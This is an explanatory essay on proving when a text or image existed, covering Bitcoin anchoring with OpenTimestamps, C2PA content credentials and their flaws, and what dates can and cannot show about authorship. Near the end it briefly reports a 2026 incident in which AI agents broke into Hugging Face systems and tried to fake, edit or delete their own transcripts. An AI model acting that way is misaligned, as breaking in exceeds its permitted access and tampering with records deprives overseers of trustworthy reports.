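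The service puts the root of its Merkle tree in a Bitcoin transaction, in a field that carries data instead of money. The miner who includes the transaction builds a second Merkle tree from all the transactions in the block and puts its root in the block's header. A complete proof leads from the file through both trees to that header. For example, the text "Hello World!" with a line break, whose digest begins 03ba204e, has a proof that ends in block 358,391, from 28 May 2015. The proof uses eleven digests to reach the root of the block's tree, so the block held between 1,025 and 2,048 transactions.

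### OpenTimestamps, pending proofs and final proofs

That example comes with OpenTimestamps, free software that Peter Todd announced in 2016. When the writer stamps her essay, the software adds a random number to the digest and hashes the result, so that nobody who sees the new hash can recognise the essay. It sends this hash to several *calendar servers*. Each server combines all the hashes that arrive within a second into a tree and stores the root. From time to time, the server records its accumulated roots in Bitcoin with a single transaction. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* lists four default calendars, which are free to use and rely on donations.

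The writer gets a *pending proof* in about a second. It contains the calendar's web address and the path from her digest to the calendar's root, but no link to Bitcoin. So far she has only the operators' promises to put the root into Bitcoin within a reasonable time and to keep the completed proof publicly available. The operators can't forge a Bitcoin date, but they could break either promise. Fassbender's draft forbids verifiers from drawing any conclusion about time from a pending proof.

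A few hours later, the writer can run an "upgrade" command that downloads the rest of the path and turns the file into a *final proof*. This step is easy to forget. The *OpenTimestamps Enricher* section of the manual for Auto Archiver, a tool that archives online material, includes a script that upgrades a whole folder of proofs on a schedule. Someone who never upgrades may discover the mistake in court, years after the calendars needed to complete the proof have closed.

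A verifier could check a final proof in 2040 without the calendars, but would need the exact essay, the proof file, software that can read that file, and the header of the right block. The verifier would compute the essay's digest, follow the steps recorded in the proof file, and compare the result with the root in the header.

The proof gives only the block's *height*, its position in the chain. In *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, a message to Bitcoin's developers, Todd (2016) explains that the proof should not include the header itself because a forger could make one fake block fairly cheaply and use it for any number of false timestamps. The verifier must therefore find the genuine header independently, ideally by running Bitcoin software that checks the whole chain.

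He should also check that other blocks have followed, because a rival branch occasionally replaces the newest blocks. Fassbender requires six blocks, including the one with the anchor. Cisbani, Ribaudo and Damiano (2026) say in another draft standard, *Distributed Ledger Time-Stamp*, that six blocks take about an hour and that people then treat the record as practically immutable.

### How exact the date is

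A final proof shows that the essay existed before a miner found a particular block. The block's height is exact, but its calendar date is less certain because it comes from the time the miner wrote in the header.

Bitcoin requires that time to be later than the median of the times in the previous eleven blocks and no more than two hours ahead of the clock on the computer that checks the block. According to a discussion on bitcoincore.reviews, computers used to adjust this clock towards those of their peers, but the main Bitcoin software now uses each computer's own clock.

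For example, suppose blocks have arrived every ten minutes, most recently at 14:00. The median of the last eleven times is 13:10. A miner who finds the next block at 14:10 can give it any time after 13:10 and up to about 16:10.

Miners often record the wrong time in a block. *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018) counts 13,618 blocks among the first 500,000 that are timestamped earlier than the block before them, about 1,000 of them by more than ten minutes. Often one miner had used a time in the future and the next had used the correct one. Szalachowski (2018), in *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps*, warns that miners can manipulate these times almost undetected, and proposes checking them against the clocks of ordinary web servers.

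For the writer's purposes, an error in the miner's time is dangerous only if the time is too early, because the timestamp is then false. In the example, a miner could date the block 13:11 when the writer had only finished her essay at 14:05. If the time is too late, it is still true that the essay existed by then.

To allow for this, Todd suggested that the verifier take the latest time in the anchor's block and the next several blocks, then add two hours for honest errors. If half of all miners were backdating, the chance that they found seven blocks in a row would be 1 in 128, so the result would be right more than 99% of the time. Tom Harding objected that miners with that much power could instead build their own branch until it became the main chain. Todd conceded that his figures apply only to miners who won't risk losing income on blocks that end up outside the main chain.

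To push the limit back further, a miner must find at least six of eleven consecutive blocks. Lopp, in *Bitcoin Timestamp Security*, calculates that a miner with 1% of the network's computing power would have to wait about 43,000 years for this, while one with half of it would find six in a row about every 12 hours. Such a streak would move the limit back only by hours. To keep Bitcoin's clock slow for weeks, miners would need to hold a majority of the computing power throughout, and anyone who compared the block timestamps with the actual date could see the lag.

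Batching adds a delay before the anchor reaches a block. In August 2026 Fassbender recorded waits of 6 minutes, 44 minutes and almost two hours for three batches. The delay can't make the date falsely early, but it can move it to the next day. If a writer submits her essay at 23:30 on 3 March, her block may well date from 4 March.

Todd considers a block's time very likely to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certain to be accurate to within a day. It is therefore sensible to claim a date rather than an hour, rounding up to the next day if the block is from late in the evening. A date is enough for the essay, since the model came out seven months later, but not for the two papers on unclonable encryption that appeared three hours apart. Even the order of the blocks wouldn't show which paper came first, because, as Todd notes, a file submitted earlier can reach the blockchain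 later.

Someone who needs both a precise time and protection against stolen keys can get an RFC 3161 token and anchor it. Cisbani and colleagues propose a standard way to store the token and its anchor together. The token would give the time to the second, and the anchor would show that nobody forged the token after the block's date.

### Who could rewrite the record

A forger who wants to insert an October essay into a block from March would have to replace that block and every block after it on any ledger. How difficult this is depends on who controls the ledger.

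| Ledger | Who could rewrite seven months | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Miners with more computing power than all the others together | Months of mining on an enormous scale |
| A small proof-of-work coin | Anyone who can bring in enough hardware from a larger coin | A much smaller amount of mining |
| A consortium's ledger | Enough of the members, acting together | The risk that somebody kept an old copy |
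| One company's private ledger | The company | Almost nothing, if no outsider has a copy |

On Bitcoin, seven months is about 31,000 blocks. Computers that follow its rules accept the valid chain with the most work behind it, so the forger must redo all that work and overtake the miners still extending the real chain. Even with twice the computing power of everyone else combined, he would need seven months to catch up, and the real chain would have grown by another seven months in that time. Replacing it would then undo fourteen months of payments around the world, which people would notice, and no essay would justify the effort.

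Smaller proof-of-work coins have the same rules but much less computing power behind them. Lopp says a coin is vulnerable if it attracts only a minority of the computing power available from its type of hardware, because the owners of the rest could attack it. In 2018 attackers twice used a *time-warp attack* on a coin called Verge, six weeks apart. In this kind of attack, miners slow down a chain's clock so that mining becomes easier. A file anchored during such an attack could get too early a date, even if the attackers had no interest in the file.

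Ethereum, the second-largest public blockchain, stopped using mining in 2022. The people who now approve its blocks deposit coins, which they can lose if they sign conflicting versions of its history. Rewriting that history would therefore mean losing deposits instead of paying for electricity.

The members of a consortium can rewrite its ledger without such an expense. They approve entries by agreement, so if enough of them accept a new version, they can produce it in minutes. Cisbani and colleagues describe the ledger's security as coming from a "network of trust". That may be good enough when the members are rivals, such as a publisher, an authors' union and a technology company, because each has reason to expose the others, but it offers little protection when they are all subsidiaries of one firm.

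A ledger that a single company runs is a database of digests. Brömme (2026) writes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an append-only log of AI agents' actions "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model" if that operator also runs the system under scrutiny. The same applies to a private ledger that an AI developer offers as proof of what it collected for training and when.

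Such a developer could anchor its ledger's latest digest in Bitcoin every day. If it then inserted an entry into last month's records, the ledger would no longer match the old anchors. The developer could still leave entries out from the start, or keep two versions of the ledger, anchor both, and show whichever one suited it.

### Claims of permanence and of needing no trust

*Prove your file existed*, from the operators of a free service, describes the service's timestamps as "verifiable forever". Sánchez de Pedro Crespo and Cuende García promise "irrefutable proofs", and think the main blockchains are unlikely to disappear for decades or even centuries. Both claims concern the ledger, which is probably the most durable part of the system, and the writer is more likely to lose something on her own computer.

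She must keep both the exact essay and the proof file. Nobody could reconstruct the proof from the essay and the blockchain, because the random number the software added at the start exists only in the proof.

The verifier also needs working software. Fassbender points out that the OpenTimestamps file format has no formal specification apart from the project's own code, and so identifies one exact release of that code by its digest. Stampery had reached version 6 by 2016, and earlier versions used an incompatible proof format. The Stampery paper also contradicts itself about the order in which to combine digests. Its explanation puts a digest on the left where its sample program puts it on the right, so software written years later from the sample program would reject genuine proofs.

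Bitcoin is only 17 years old, so predicting whether it will survive for centuries is guesswork. But a verifier could still check a timestamp if Bitcoin became worthless or stopped running, provided he had a reliable copy of its headers, which total less than 100 megabytes. If Bitcoin collapsed, abandoned mining hardware might make it cheap to build a rival history. Verifiers could then rely on copies of the headers that libraries and archives had saved before the collapse, as they can with the microfilmed newspapers. SHA-256 might also fail one day, and the owner would need to have renewed the proof before then, as with a TSA's token.

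Vendors also say that anchoring removes the need to trust anybody. The makers of UTS, which adapts OpenTimestamps to Ethereum, advertise "No trusted third party". A verifier who checks the whole chain himself needs to trust almost nobody, but few people do this check. Sánchez de Pedro Crespo and Cuende García tell users to look up the transaction on a *block explorer*, a website that displays the contents of a blockchain. The JavaScript version of OpenTimestamps tries the user's own Bitcoin software first and otherwise queries block explorers. Someone who relies on a single explorer trusts its operator to report the real header.

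Fassbender acknowledges that the verification tool his own organisation publishes gets headers from only one explorer, so under his draft it should never report a proof as valid, only as "unverifiable". In practice the risk is small, because a verifier can compare several explorers and a false header would be easy to expose. A party to a serious dispute should still have an expert check the anchor against a full copy of the chain.

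Some vendors overstate what the date means. Starling Lab's *Timestamp Verification* says that anchoring records "the absolute moment an asset was first observed" and establishes a "first known creation" that is nearly impossible to refute. The anchor records only when a digest entered a block, and anyone with an older copy of the asset can refute the claim that it was first created then. Gipp, Meuschke and Gernandt (2015), in *Decentralized Trusted Timestamping using the Crypto Currency Bitcoin*, present their service as a way for authors and others to prove that they possessed some information at a given time, but a block, like a TSA's token, doesn't name the person who had the file.

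### Tokens as evidence of authorship

Some artists and writers go further and *mint* a non-fungible token (NFT) for a work. An NFT is a numbered entry in a blockchain, usually with a link to a picture or text. The blockchain records which key controls the entry, and the holder of that key can transfer control to another key by signing a transaction.

Todd warns people who want to put land titles on a blockchain that timestamps alone don't stop an owner from selling the same property twice. A blockchain token does stop its holder from selling it twice, because only one key can control it at a time. But different people can mint tokens for the same work. The writer might mint one for her essay on 3 March, and a stranger might mint another on 11 March. Both would be valid entries, each with its own history of owners, because the software doesn't check who wrote the essay.

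The token may not date the essay. If it contains the essay's digest, it works as an ordinary anchor and also shows that whoever held the minting key had the digest by the time the token was minted. If the writer can tie the key to herself, this is some evidence that she held the file. But many tokens contain only a web link, and the website's owner can change the linked text without altering the token. Someone who buys the token gets control of the blockchain entry, but gets the copyright only if the writer separately agrees to transfer it.

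Anchoring can still help establish who made a work if people anchor evidence about its making. Todd's client Verisart used timestamps for art provenance records, such as gallery receipts. A timestamped receipt could still be false, but a forger would have had to prepare it before the date of the block. If the block predates the artist's fame, that rules out anyone who only thought of the fraud once the artist was famous.

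## Content credentials and the dates they carry

A content credential is a signed record, usually stored inside the file, of where the file came from and what people and programs have done to it since. A TSA's token and a blockchain anchor date a file but don't record how it was made. The credential format belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera to produce such records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA (2026) dates version 2.3 of the format's specification to January 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April.

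### The parts of a manifest

C2PA's technical name for a content credential is a *manifest*. It has three parts:

- *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as when a camera took a picture or that somebody cropped it. One assertion must contain a digest of the file itself.
- The *claim* is a list of the assertions, with a digest of each.
- The *claim signature* is a digital signature on the claim.

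Suppose that on 4 May 2026 the writer, more careful after last year's dispute, photographs a page of handwritten notes for her next essay. Her camera supports content credentials. It computes a digest of the image and stores the digest in an assertion. It then adds assertions giving the time and the camera model, lists all the assertions in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key stored in its memory.

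To alter the photograph undetected, a forger would also have to change the assertion, the claim and the signature. If he changes a word in the photographed notes, the image no longer matches the digest in the assertion. If he replaces that digest, the assertion no longer matches its entry in the claim. If he then corrects the claim, the signature is no longer valid, and he can't make a new one without the camera's key.

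The digest can't cover the whole file, because the manifest that contains the digest is part of the file. The camera therefore leaves the manifest out of the digest and records which range of bytes it skipped. The specification also lets it skip other parts of the file, which is riskier. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of the format, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put a photograph's location in a skipped range. When they replaced the location with a false one, a validator (a program that checks credentials) displayed the false location without a warning.

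### From the camera to the publisher

Before sending the photograph to her publisher, the writer crops and brightens it. The edited file no longer matches the camera's digest. An editing program that supports credentials copies the camera's manifest unchanged into the new file as the record of an *ingredient*. It then adds a second manifest, which lists the two edits, refers to the first manifest and contains the digest of the edited image. It signs this manifest with a different key.

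She can have the program remove some of the camera's assertions, such as one that gives her location. The new manifest must then record which kind of assertion was removed. The program must not remove the list of actions or the file's digest.

The publisher's validator carries out these checks:

1. Find the newest manifest, which is the last one in the file.
2. Look for a trusted timestamp, which determines the date on which the signer's certificate had to be in force.
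3. Check the signature and trace the certificate back to an authority on a *trust list*.
4. Find out whether anyone has revoked the certificate. The validator can skip asking the authority online.
5. Compute the digest of each assertion, compare it with the claim, and check the camera's manifest too.
6. Compute the digest of the edited image and compare it with the one in the newest manifest.

C2PA calls a manifest *valid* if its signature is good and nobody has altered it, and *trusted* if its certificate also leads back to a trust list. Someone who signs with a certificate they made themselves can produce a valid manifest, but validators shouldn't report it as trusted unless their users have chosen to trust that certificate.

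The publisher can't check the camera's digest, because she has only the cropped picture. She can see that the camera signed some photograph, and she may have a thumbnail of it, but she is relying on the editing program's record that the cropped picture came from that photograph and that nobody made any other change. The writer should therefore keep the original file, so that an expert can check the camera's signature against the image it covers.

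### What the dates are worth

A single photograph can carry several dates from different sources.

| Date | Where it comes from | What a dishonest signer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Creation time, in an assertion or the file's ordinary metadata | The device's clock, or somebody who typed it in | Give any date |
| Claimed signing time | The signing device or program | Give any date, though an implausible one may produce a notice |
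| Trusted timestamp | A TSA on a trust list | Ask for it late, but not back-date it |

The creation time can be wrong even if the signer is honest. If a writer sets her camera's clock to 2019 and photographs notes she wrote yesterday, the camera may record 2019 and sign it. Under C2PA, the signer isn't responsible for a date in ordinary metadata, even when the file's digest covers it. The signer is responsible if the camera puts the date in a C2PA assertion, but the date still comes from the same clock.

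C2PA added the claimed signing time in version 2.2, in May 2025, partly for devices that can't reach a trusted clock. A validator may check that this time falls within the validity period of the signer's certificate and isn't later than any trusted timestamp. If a camera's certificate dates from January 2026, a claimed time in 2019 would produce a notice but wouldn't invalidate the manifest. A claimed time in February 2026 would pass, even if the camera signed the file that May.

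To get a trusted timestamp, the signing program uses the RFC 3161 protocol to send a TSA the digest of the claim signature. The signature covers the claim, the claim covers the assertions, and one of the assertions covers the image. The token therefore shows that the image and every assertion about it existed by the token's date, but not that the assertions are true. If the camera recorded 2019 as the creation date, a token from May 2026 shows only that somebody was claiming 2019 by May 2026.

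C2PA keeps a list of approved TSAs, separate from its list for signers. Validators ignore a token unless its TSA is on that list or on another list they have been set up to accept.

A camera often has no internet connection when it takes a picture, so a program can add the timestamp later in an *update manifest*, which adds information without changing the image. If the writer takes the photograph on a train at 10:00 and her laptop adds a timestamp at 18:30, the trusted time is 18:30, and only the camera's clock supports 10:00.

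A manifest also needs a timestamp to stay valid after the signer's certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

If the manifest has a trusted timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid on that date. C2PA says this check can keep working indefinitely. That assumes the signature methods stay secure, and version 2.3 of the specification allows only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, not post-quantum ones.

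#### Replacing a timestamp

The signed part of a manifest doesn't include the timestamp, because the program requests the timestamp after signing. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that someone can therefore remove the timestamp token and attach a different one without breaking the signature. Validators then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original.

This attack is of limited use to a forger because an honest TSA puts the current time in every token, so a replacement token can only make the photograph look newer. The new token's time must also fall within the validity period of the signer's certificate. A rival could circulate a copy of the writer's photograph dated October, but the writer's own copy would still have the token from May. To make a file look older, a forger would need a dishonest TSA or a stolen TSA key.

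Version 2.3 doesn't require validators to check whether a time-stamping authority's certificate has been revoked. A validator could therefore follow the rules and still accept a back-dated token signed with a key known to be stolen.

Someone who needs to prove only a date is better off with an ordinary RFC 3161 token for the original file, which is just as strong as a content credential and simpler to check. A content credential is worth the extra complexity when the dispute also concerns how somebody made the file.

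### Who vouches for what

In a trusted manifest, a certificate authority attests that a key belongs to a certain kind of device or program. The device or program attests to the assertions it created, and the TSA attests to the time, but none of them attests to authorship.

C2PA chose this arrangement deliberately. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, it removed identified humans from the core format and introduced a trust list intended for hardware and software. Makers can have their products certified through a conformance programme. Golaszewski and colleagues criticise the programme for relying largely on makers' own reports about their products, without examining how the products work or reading their code.

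The claim lists *created* assertions, which the signer vouches for, separately from *gathered* ones, which came from elsewhere. Anything a person types should be in the gathered list. If the writer enters her name as the author, a validator can confirm that nobody has changed the name since the program signed the file, but the program cannot determine whether it is correct.

She can make a stronger link with an *identity assertion*, which Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines as an addition to the format. She uses a separate digital identity to sign a statement of her role in making the file. The signature shows that whoever controls that identity claimed that role. As with any signature, someone who had only copied her notes could sign the same claim. C2PA warns that the reliability of the name depends on which identity scheme the person used.

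Validation therefore tests the record, not whether what it says is true. C2PA's guiding principles say that its specifications should not judge "whether a given set of provenance data is 'good' or 'bad'". *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, also says that validated provenance does not prove that the content is true. The reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

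### AI labels and missing credentials

In C2PA's format, a manifest for a new or edited file must include a list of actions, which starts with either creating the file or opening an existing one. The signer declares AI generation in the creation entry's *digital source type*, which has one value for a picture from a camera and another, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", for the output of an AI model. The signer can also state whether the list of actions is complete, and version 2.3 recommends doing so.

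When an AI company's own software signs a picture as AI-generated, the label is good evidence, since the company has little reason to lie. But the label can still mislead readers. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. For example, someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by having an AI tool retouch one corner and then pointing to the label. Young and colleagues suggest that validators show where the picture was edited.

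A file may lack a credential for many reasons. The camera or program may not support credentials, or the user may have turned them off. A person who wants to hide the use of AI can delete the manifest, and C2PA's security guidance states that the format offers no protection against complete removal. People also often remove credentials by accident. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip them.

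In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real. The test shows that viewers can't count on seeing credentials, though one video isn't enough to measure how often platforms keep them.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes that a missing credential leaves a file's origin unresolved. A publisher therefore shouldn't suspect an essay because it lacks a credential, or treat the absence of an AI label as evidence that a person wrote it.

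### Credentials in plain text

Most disputes over authorship concern text, which is harder to label than a photograph. C2PA has supported PDFs for years, and since November 2023 it has also supported word-processor files and e-books. These formats have room for extra data, but a plain text file contains only characters, so until version 2.3 of the standard its manifest had to be in a separate file.

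Version 2.3 hides the manifest in the text as a run of invisible characters called *variation selectors*. A variation selector normally changes the appearance of the visible character before it, for instance by turning a plain symbol into a coloured emoji. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, one for each value a byte can have, so a program can write any manifest by using one selector per byte. A 10,000-byte manifest would add 10,000 invisible characters to the writer's essay, taking up nearly 40,000 bytes. If the essay ran to 2,000 words, it would have almost as many invisible characters as visible ones.

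*c2pa_unstructured_text*, the manual for a programming library, says the method lets provenance survive copying and pasting between systems that don't exchange files. Whether it does depends on how people and programs handle the text.

| What happens to the essay | What happens to the credential |
|---|---|
| Someone copies all of it into a program that keeps the invisible characters | It survives and passes validation |
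| Someone copies one paragraph | It disappears, or fails if the selection included the invisible characters |
| Someone retypes it, prints it or takes a screenshot | It disappears |
| A program changes the line breaks or turns straight quotation marks into curly ones | It survives but no longer matches the text |
| A website removes unusual characters | It disappears |
| Someone pastes in a passage from another essay, complete with its own credential | The validator finds two manifests and reports an error |

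A plagiarist can also delete the invisible characters in a few seconds and have a program sign the essay again, which would give his copy a valid credential. If the writer's credential has a trusted timestamp and she kept the original, hers would have the earlier date, but an ordinary timestamp without a credential would have given her the same advantage.

A 2026 document on the Unicode Consortium's website argues that the method uses valid characters but breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. Developers of other programs therefore have little reason to preserve those characters.

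The specification recommends the invisible characters only where no other method is feasible. Version 2.4 defines two alternatives, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, another programming library. One puts the manifest in a visible block, such as a comment in source code, and the other is for web pages. With either method, somebody who copies only the words leaves the manifest behind.

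### Recovering a lost credential

If a platform strips the manifest from the writer's photograph, she may be able to recover it through a *soft binding*, which identifies the picture by its appearance instead of its exact bytes. One common kind is a *watermark*, a faint pattern that a program hides in the picture and that can carry an identifying number. The other is a *fingerprint*, a value that a program computes from the picture's visible features, so that a resized copy gives the same or a similar value.

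Either method works only if somebody stored a copy of the manifest elsewhere. For example, the writer's editing program might put watermark number 5518 in the photograph and save a copy of the manifest in an online repository under that number. A social platform then compresses the photograph and removes the manifest from the file. A reader's software finds the number in the compressed photograph and uses it to retrieve the stored copy.

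The retrieved manifest contains the original file's digest, which doesn't match the compressed copy's. The watermark therefore suggests where the copy came from but doesn't show that it is unaltered. The trusted timestamp dates the original file, not the copy. For this reason, C2PA forbids using a soft binding, such as a watermark, in place of an exact digest.

Someone could also deliberately attach the wrong history to a picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can make a picture whose soft binding matches that of someone else's picture, so that it picks up the other picture's genuine credential. Young and colleagues think that fingerprints can't give high-confidence results and are best left to investigators who examine files by hand. They are more hopeful about a watermark that leads to a manifest signed in a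 secure environment.

Soft bindings are much less useful for an essay. A text watermark has to be encoded in the choice of words, and Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat every known method. The methods also work less well on short passages.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In late August 2025, Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera as a beta feature. Within days, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors known as Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the camera could combine several images and sign the result, even if one of them came from a camera without credentials. Horshack later produced a signed, exact digital copy of an AI-generated image.

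Horshack didn't steal a key or break any cryptography. The signature correctly showed that a Z6 III with a Nikon certificate had signed that exact file and that nobody had changed it since. People also inferred that the camera had photographed the scene, but that inference depended on Nikon's software signing only photographs the camera had taken.

Nikon suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company also said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The suspension only stopped more cameras from getting certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems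 in photo authentication* said a full solution would probably need new camera software.

Revoking the certificates didn't solve the problem either. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of the Z6 III's certificate to November 2025. They later ran an AI image signed by one of these cameras through two validators. Adobe's reported the signature as valid, Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

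The specification makes the online check optional because asking about a certificate can reveal which file somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to make the check compulsory and to let validators download lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal less. The specification currently forbids such lists.

Even a compulsory check might miss some forgeries. A program can store proof, alongside the signature, that its certificate was in good standing when it signed. If the file also has a trusted timestamp, a validator may rely on that proof without checking the certificate's status again. This is sensible if a thief steals a key in November, because honest pictures signed in September stay valid. But Nikon's flaw existed from the start, so a forgery signed in September with the stored proof and a timestamp could still pass, and its credential would look the same as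 an honest picture's.

C2PA has since introduced security levels for certificates in version 2.3, so validators can tell well-protected devices from poorly protected ones. Young and colleagues argue that conventional cameras without a connection can't give high-confidence results, and that makers should build secure hardware into them. Other manufacturers have gone ahead, including Canon (2026), which announced a service for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that issues certificates and applies trusted timestamps to pictures from two of its cameras. Golaszewski and colleagues still advise against relying on content credentials in journalism or as legal evidence until C2PA fixes the weaknesses they found.

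Better cameras would provide stronger evidence that the writer's photograph of her notes is genuine, but they wouldn't show that the notes were her own work, because she could have copied a chatbot's answer by hand before taking the picture.

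## What an earlier date rules out and what it leaves open

Suppose the writer's timestamp of 3 March 2025 has passed every check an expert could make. Then no model created after that date wrote the essay, and the writer didn't copy it from anything created later. If the company answered her complaint by saying she got the essay from its October model, the timestamp alone would refute that claim.

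To rule out a source, she needs a latest date for her own text and an earliest date for the source. People often forget the second. Suppose a rival publishes a similar essay with a timestamp of 20 March. The timestamp proves only that he had written it by then, so she could still have copied it. He may have finished it in February and read it aloud to her. She would need evidence that his essay didn't exist on 3 March, for example that its whole argument is a reply to a speech given on 10 March.

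An earliest date is easier to find for an AI model. A model that can describe events from June 2025 can't have finished its training in March 2025. But the same company's previous model could have, and successive models from one company often write alike. The timestamp can't disprove a reply from the company that the older model wrote the essay and the new one produced a similar passage because the two had similar training.

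### Writing from before ChatGPT

A date before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, rules out ChatGPT but not the language models that already existed. People sometimes treat such a date as proof that a human wrote the text, which it is not.

| Sound date on the text | Models it rules out | Models it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2019 | GPT-2 and everything later | Older programs, which wrote short or formulaic text |
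| February 2019 to May 2020 | GPT-3 and everything later | GPT-2, which soon lost the thread |
| June 2020 to 29 November 2022 | ChatGPT and everything later | GPT-3, and the writing tools that companies built on it |
| From 30 November 2022 | Only models that appeared after the date | Every model available by then |

How much this matters depends on the length of the text. GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so anyone who wanted a coherent novel from it had to direct it scene by scene. A timestamp from 2021 is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a 300-word product review, but strong evidence that a person did most of the work on a 300-page novel. For a full-length draft from 2019, like the one Orelien said he had, a timestamp would be close to conclusive.

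Even then, the earlier date would show only that a person wrote the draft, and that person might have been a ghostwriter. Machine translation was also good by 2019, so the draft could be a program's translation of a story that a person wrote in another language.

### Gaps that a true date leaves

Suppose an editor receives an unpublished story by e-mail on Monday and tries to pass it off as his own. He signs it with his own key and has the signature timestamped that evening. His timestamp is genuine, and it is the only one because the author never timestamped the story. She can still rebut his claim with earlier evidence, such as the e-mail and her drafts. Her lack of a timestamp isn't evidence against her, because most writers never make one.

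For anything written today, the date on a timestamp is almost no evidence about whether a machine wrote it. If a man asks a chatbot for a story at noon and timestamps the result at 12:05, his token is just as valid as one for a story he spent a year writing. To support a claim that he wrote the story himself, he would need a process record, such as an edit log.

An earlier timestamp also doesn't prove that a text was written first. Suppose Ana finishes an article in January and timestamps it in June, while Ben writes a similar one in April and timestamps it in May. Ben has the earlier timestamp, even though Ana wrote her article first. An institution can avoid this problem by rewarding whoever files first, as patent offices generally do, but that rule doesn't establish who had the idea first.

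Even if Ana could prove that she finished in January, Ben may not have copied her. Two lawyers who read the same judgment on the same morning may well find the same flaw in it. Her earlier date makes copying possible, but she still has to show that Ben saw her article and that the two texts are too similar for coincidence. Copying is easier to prove if the text contains something nobody would think of independently, such as a canary, a random sequence planted for this purpose.

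A harmless change can also stop a document from matching its timestamp. If two people export the same chatbot conversation, one program may write the date as 3/3/2025 and the other as 2025-03-03, and the digests won't match. Brömme recommends converting records to one fixed format before computing the digest, with rules for details such as character encoding, dates and attachments. If a writer revises an essay but keeps the timestamped file, a reader can compare the two versions and see which sentences the old date covers.

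Finally, a false document can have a true date. If a researcher invents measurements and timestamps them the same evening, the timestamp is sound evidence that the data existed that evening, but not that they are real. Brömme warns that someone who controls an AI agent's logging software could likewise suppress the real messages and anchor a harmless substitute. He cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts. Anchoring a transcript would expose later edits, but not anything faked before the anchor's date.

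### Selective revelation

A cheat can also mislead people with a timestamp on a genuine, unaltered text by hiding how many other texts she timestamped. Suppose a forecaster who wants to look brilliant picks ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether a certain lawsuit will succeed. She writes and timestamps a file for each of the 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of answers. At the end of the year, she publishes the one file with every answer correct and deletes the other 1,023.

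Every check on that file succeeds. An honest forecaster guessing at random would have had one chance in 1,024 of a perfect score, so readers are impressed. The table shows how the odds of a perfect score change with the number of different forecasts she makes in secret, assuming each question is equally likely to go either way.

| Secret forecasts | Chance that one is perfect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%) |
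| 32 | 1 in 32 (about 3%) |
| 512 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,024 | Certain |

If nine right answers out of ten would be impressive enough, 128 well-chosen forecasts guarantee it.

The fraud requires only one timestamp, because she can combine all 1,024 digests in a Merkle tree and timestamp the root. The proof she reveals then contains ten digests and looks the same as the proof of an honest person whose digest was combined with those of 1,023 strangers.

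Chatbots make a similar trick possible with ideas. Someone could generate 10,000 plot outlines with a chatbot, timestamp them, and wait for a film studio or an AI model to produce something close to one of them. The outline he then reveals would be older than the later work and might closely resemble it, but with 10,000 outlines he was likely to find a match.

There are three common remedies:

- *Publish one commitment.* The forecaster posts a single digest where her readers will see it, and says in advance that it is her only forecast. To cheat, she would have to post 1,024 digests in front of the same readers.
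- *Disclose how many there are.* If she says that she made 20 forecasts, readers can work out that a guesser would have had about a 2% chance of getting one perfect. This relies on her honesty unless somebody else keeps the count.
- *Commit under a known identity.* If all her commitments appear under her name on one public list, anyone can count them. She could still use 1,024 false names, so the list's operator must check who people are, or readers must ignore names they don't know.

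Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that searches for formulas for mathematical constants, used such a list in a July 2026 contest that asked AI systems to prove a set of formulas. Its website showed each submission's SHA-256 digest next to the entrant's name and the time to the second. The list has about 160 entries, more than 20 of them from one person. One weakness is that some entrants gave only initials, and one called himself "11". Another is that the times come from the organisers' own website, so outsiders must trust its clock.

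Some of the formulas were open conjectures, and the organisers promised to credit accepted proofs of these in order of submission. The digests could settle who submitted first, and would also show whether an organiser had later replaced one entrant's file with another's.

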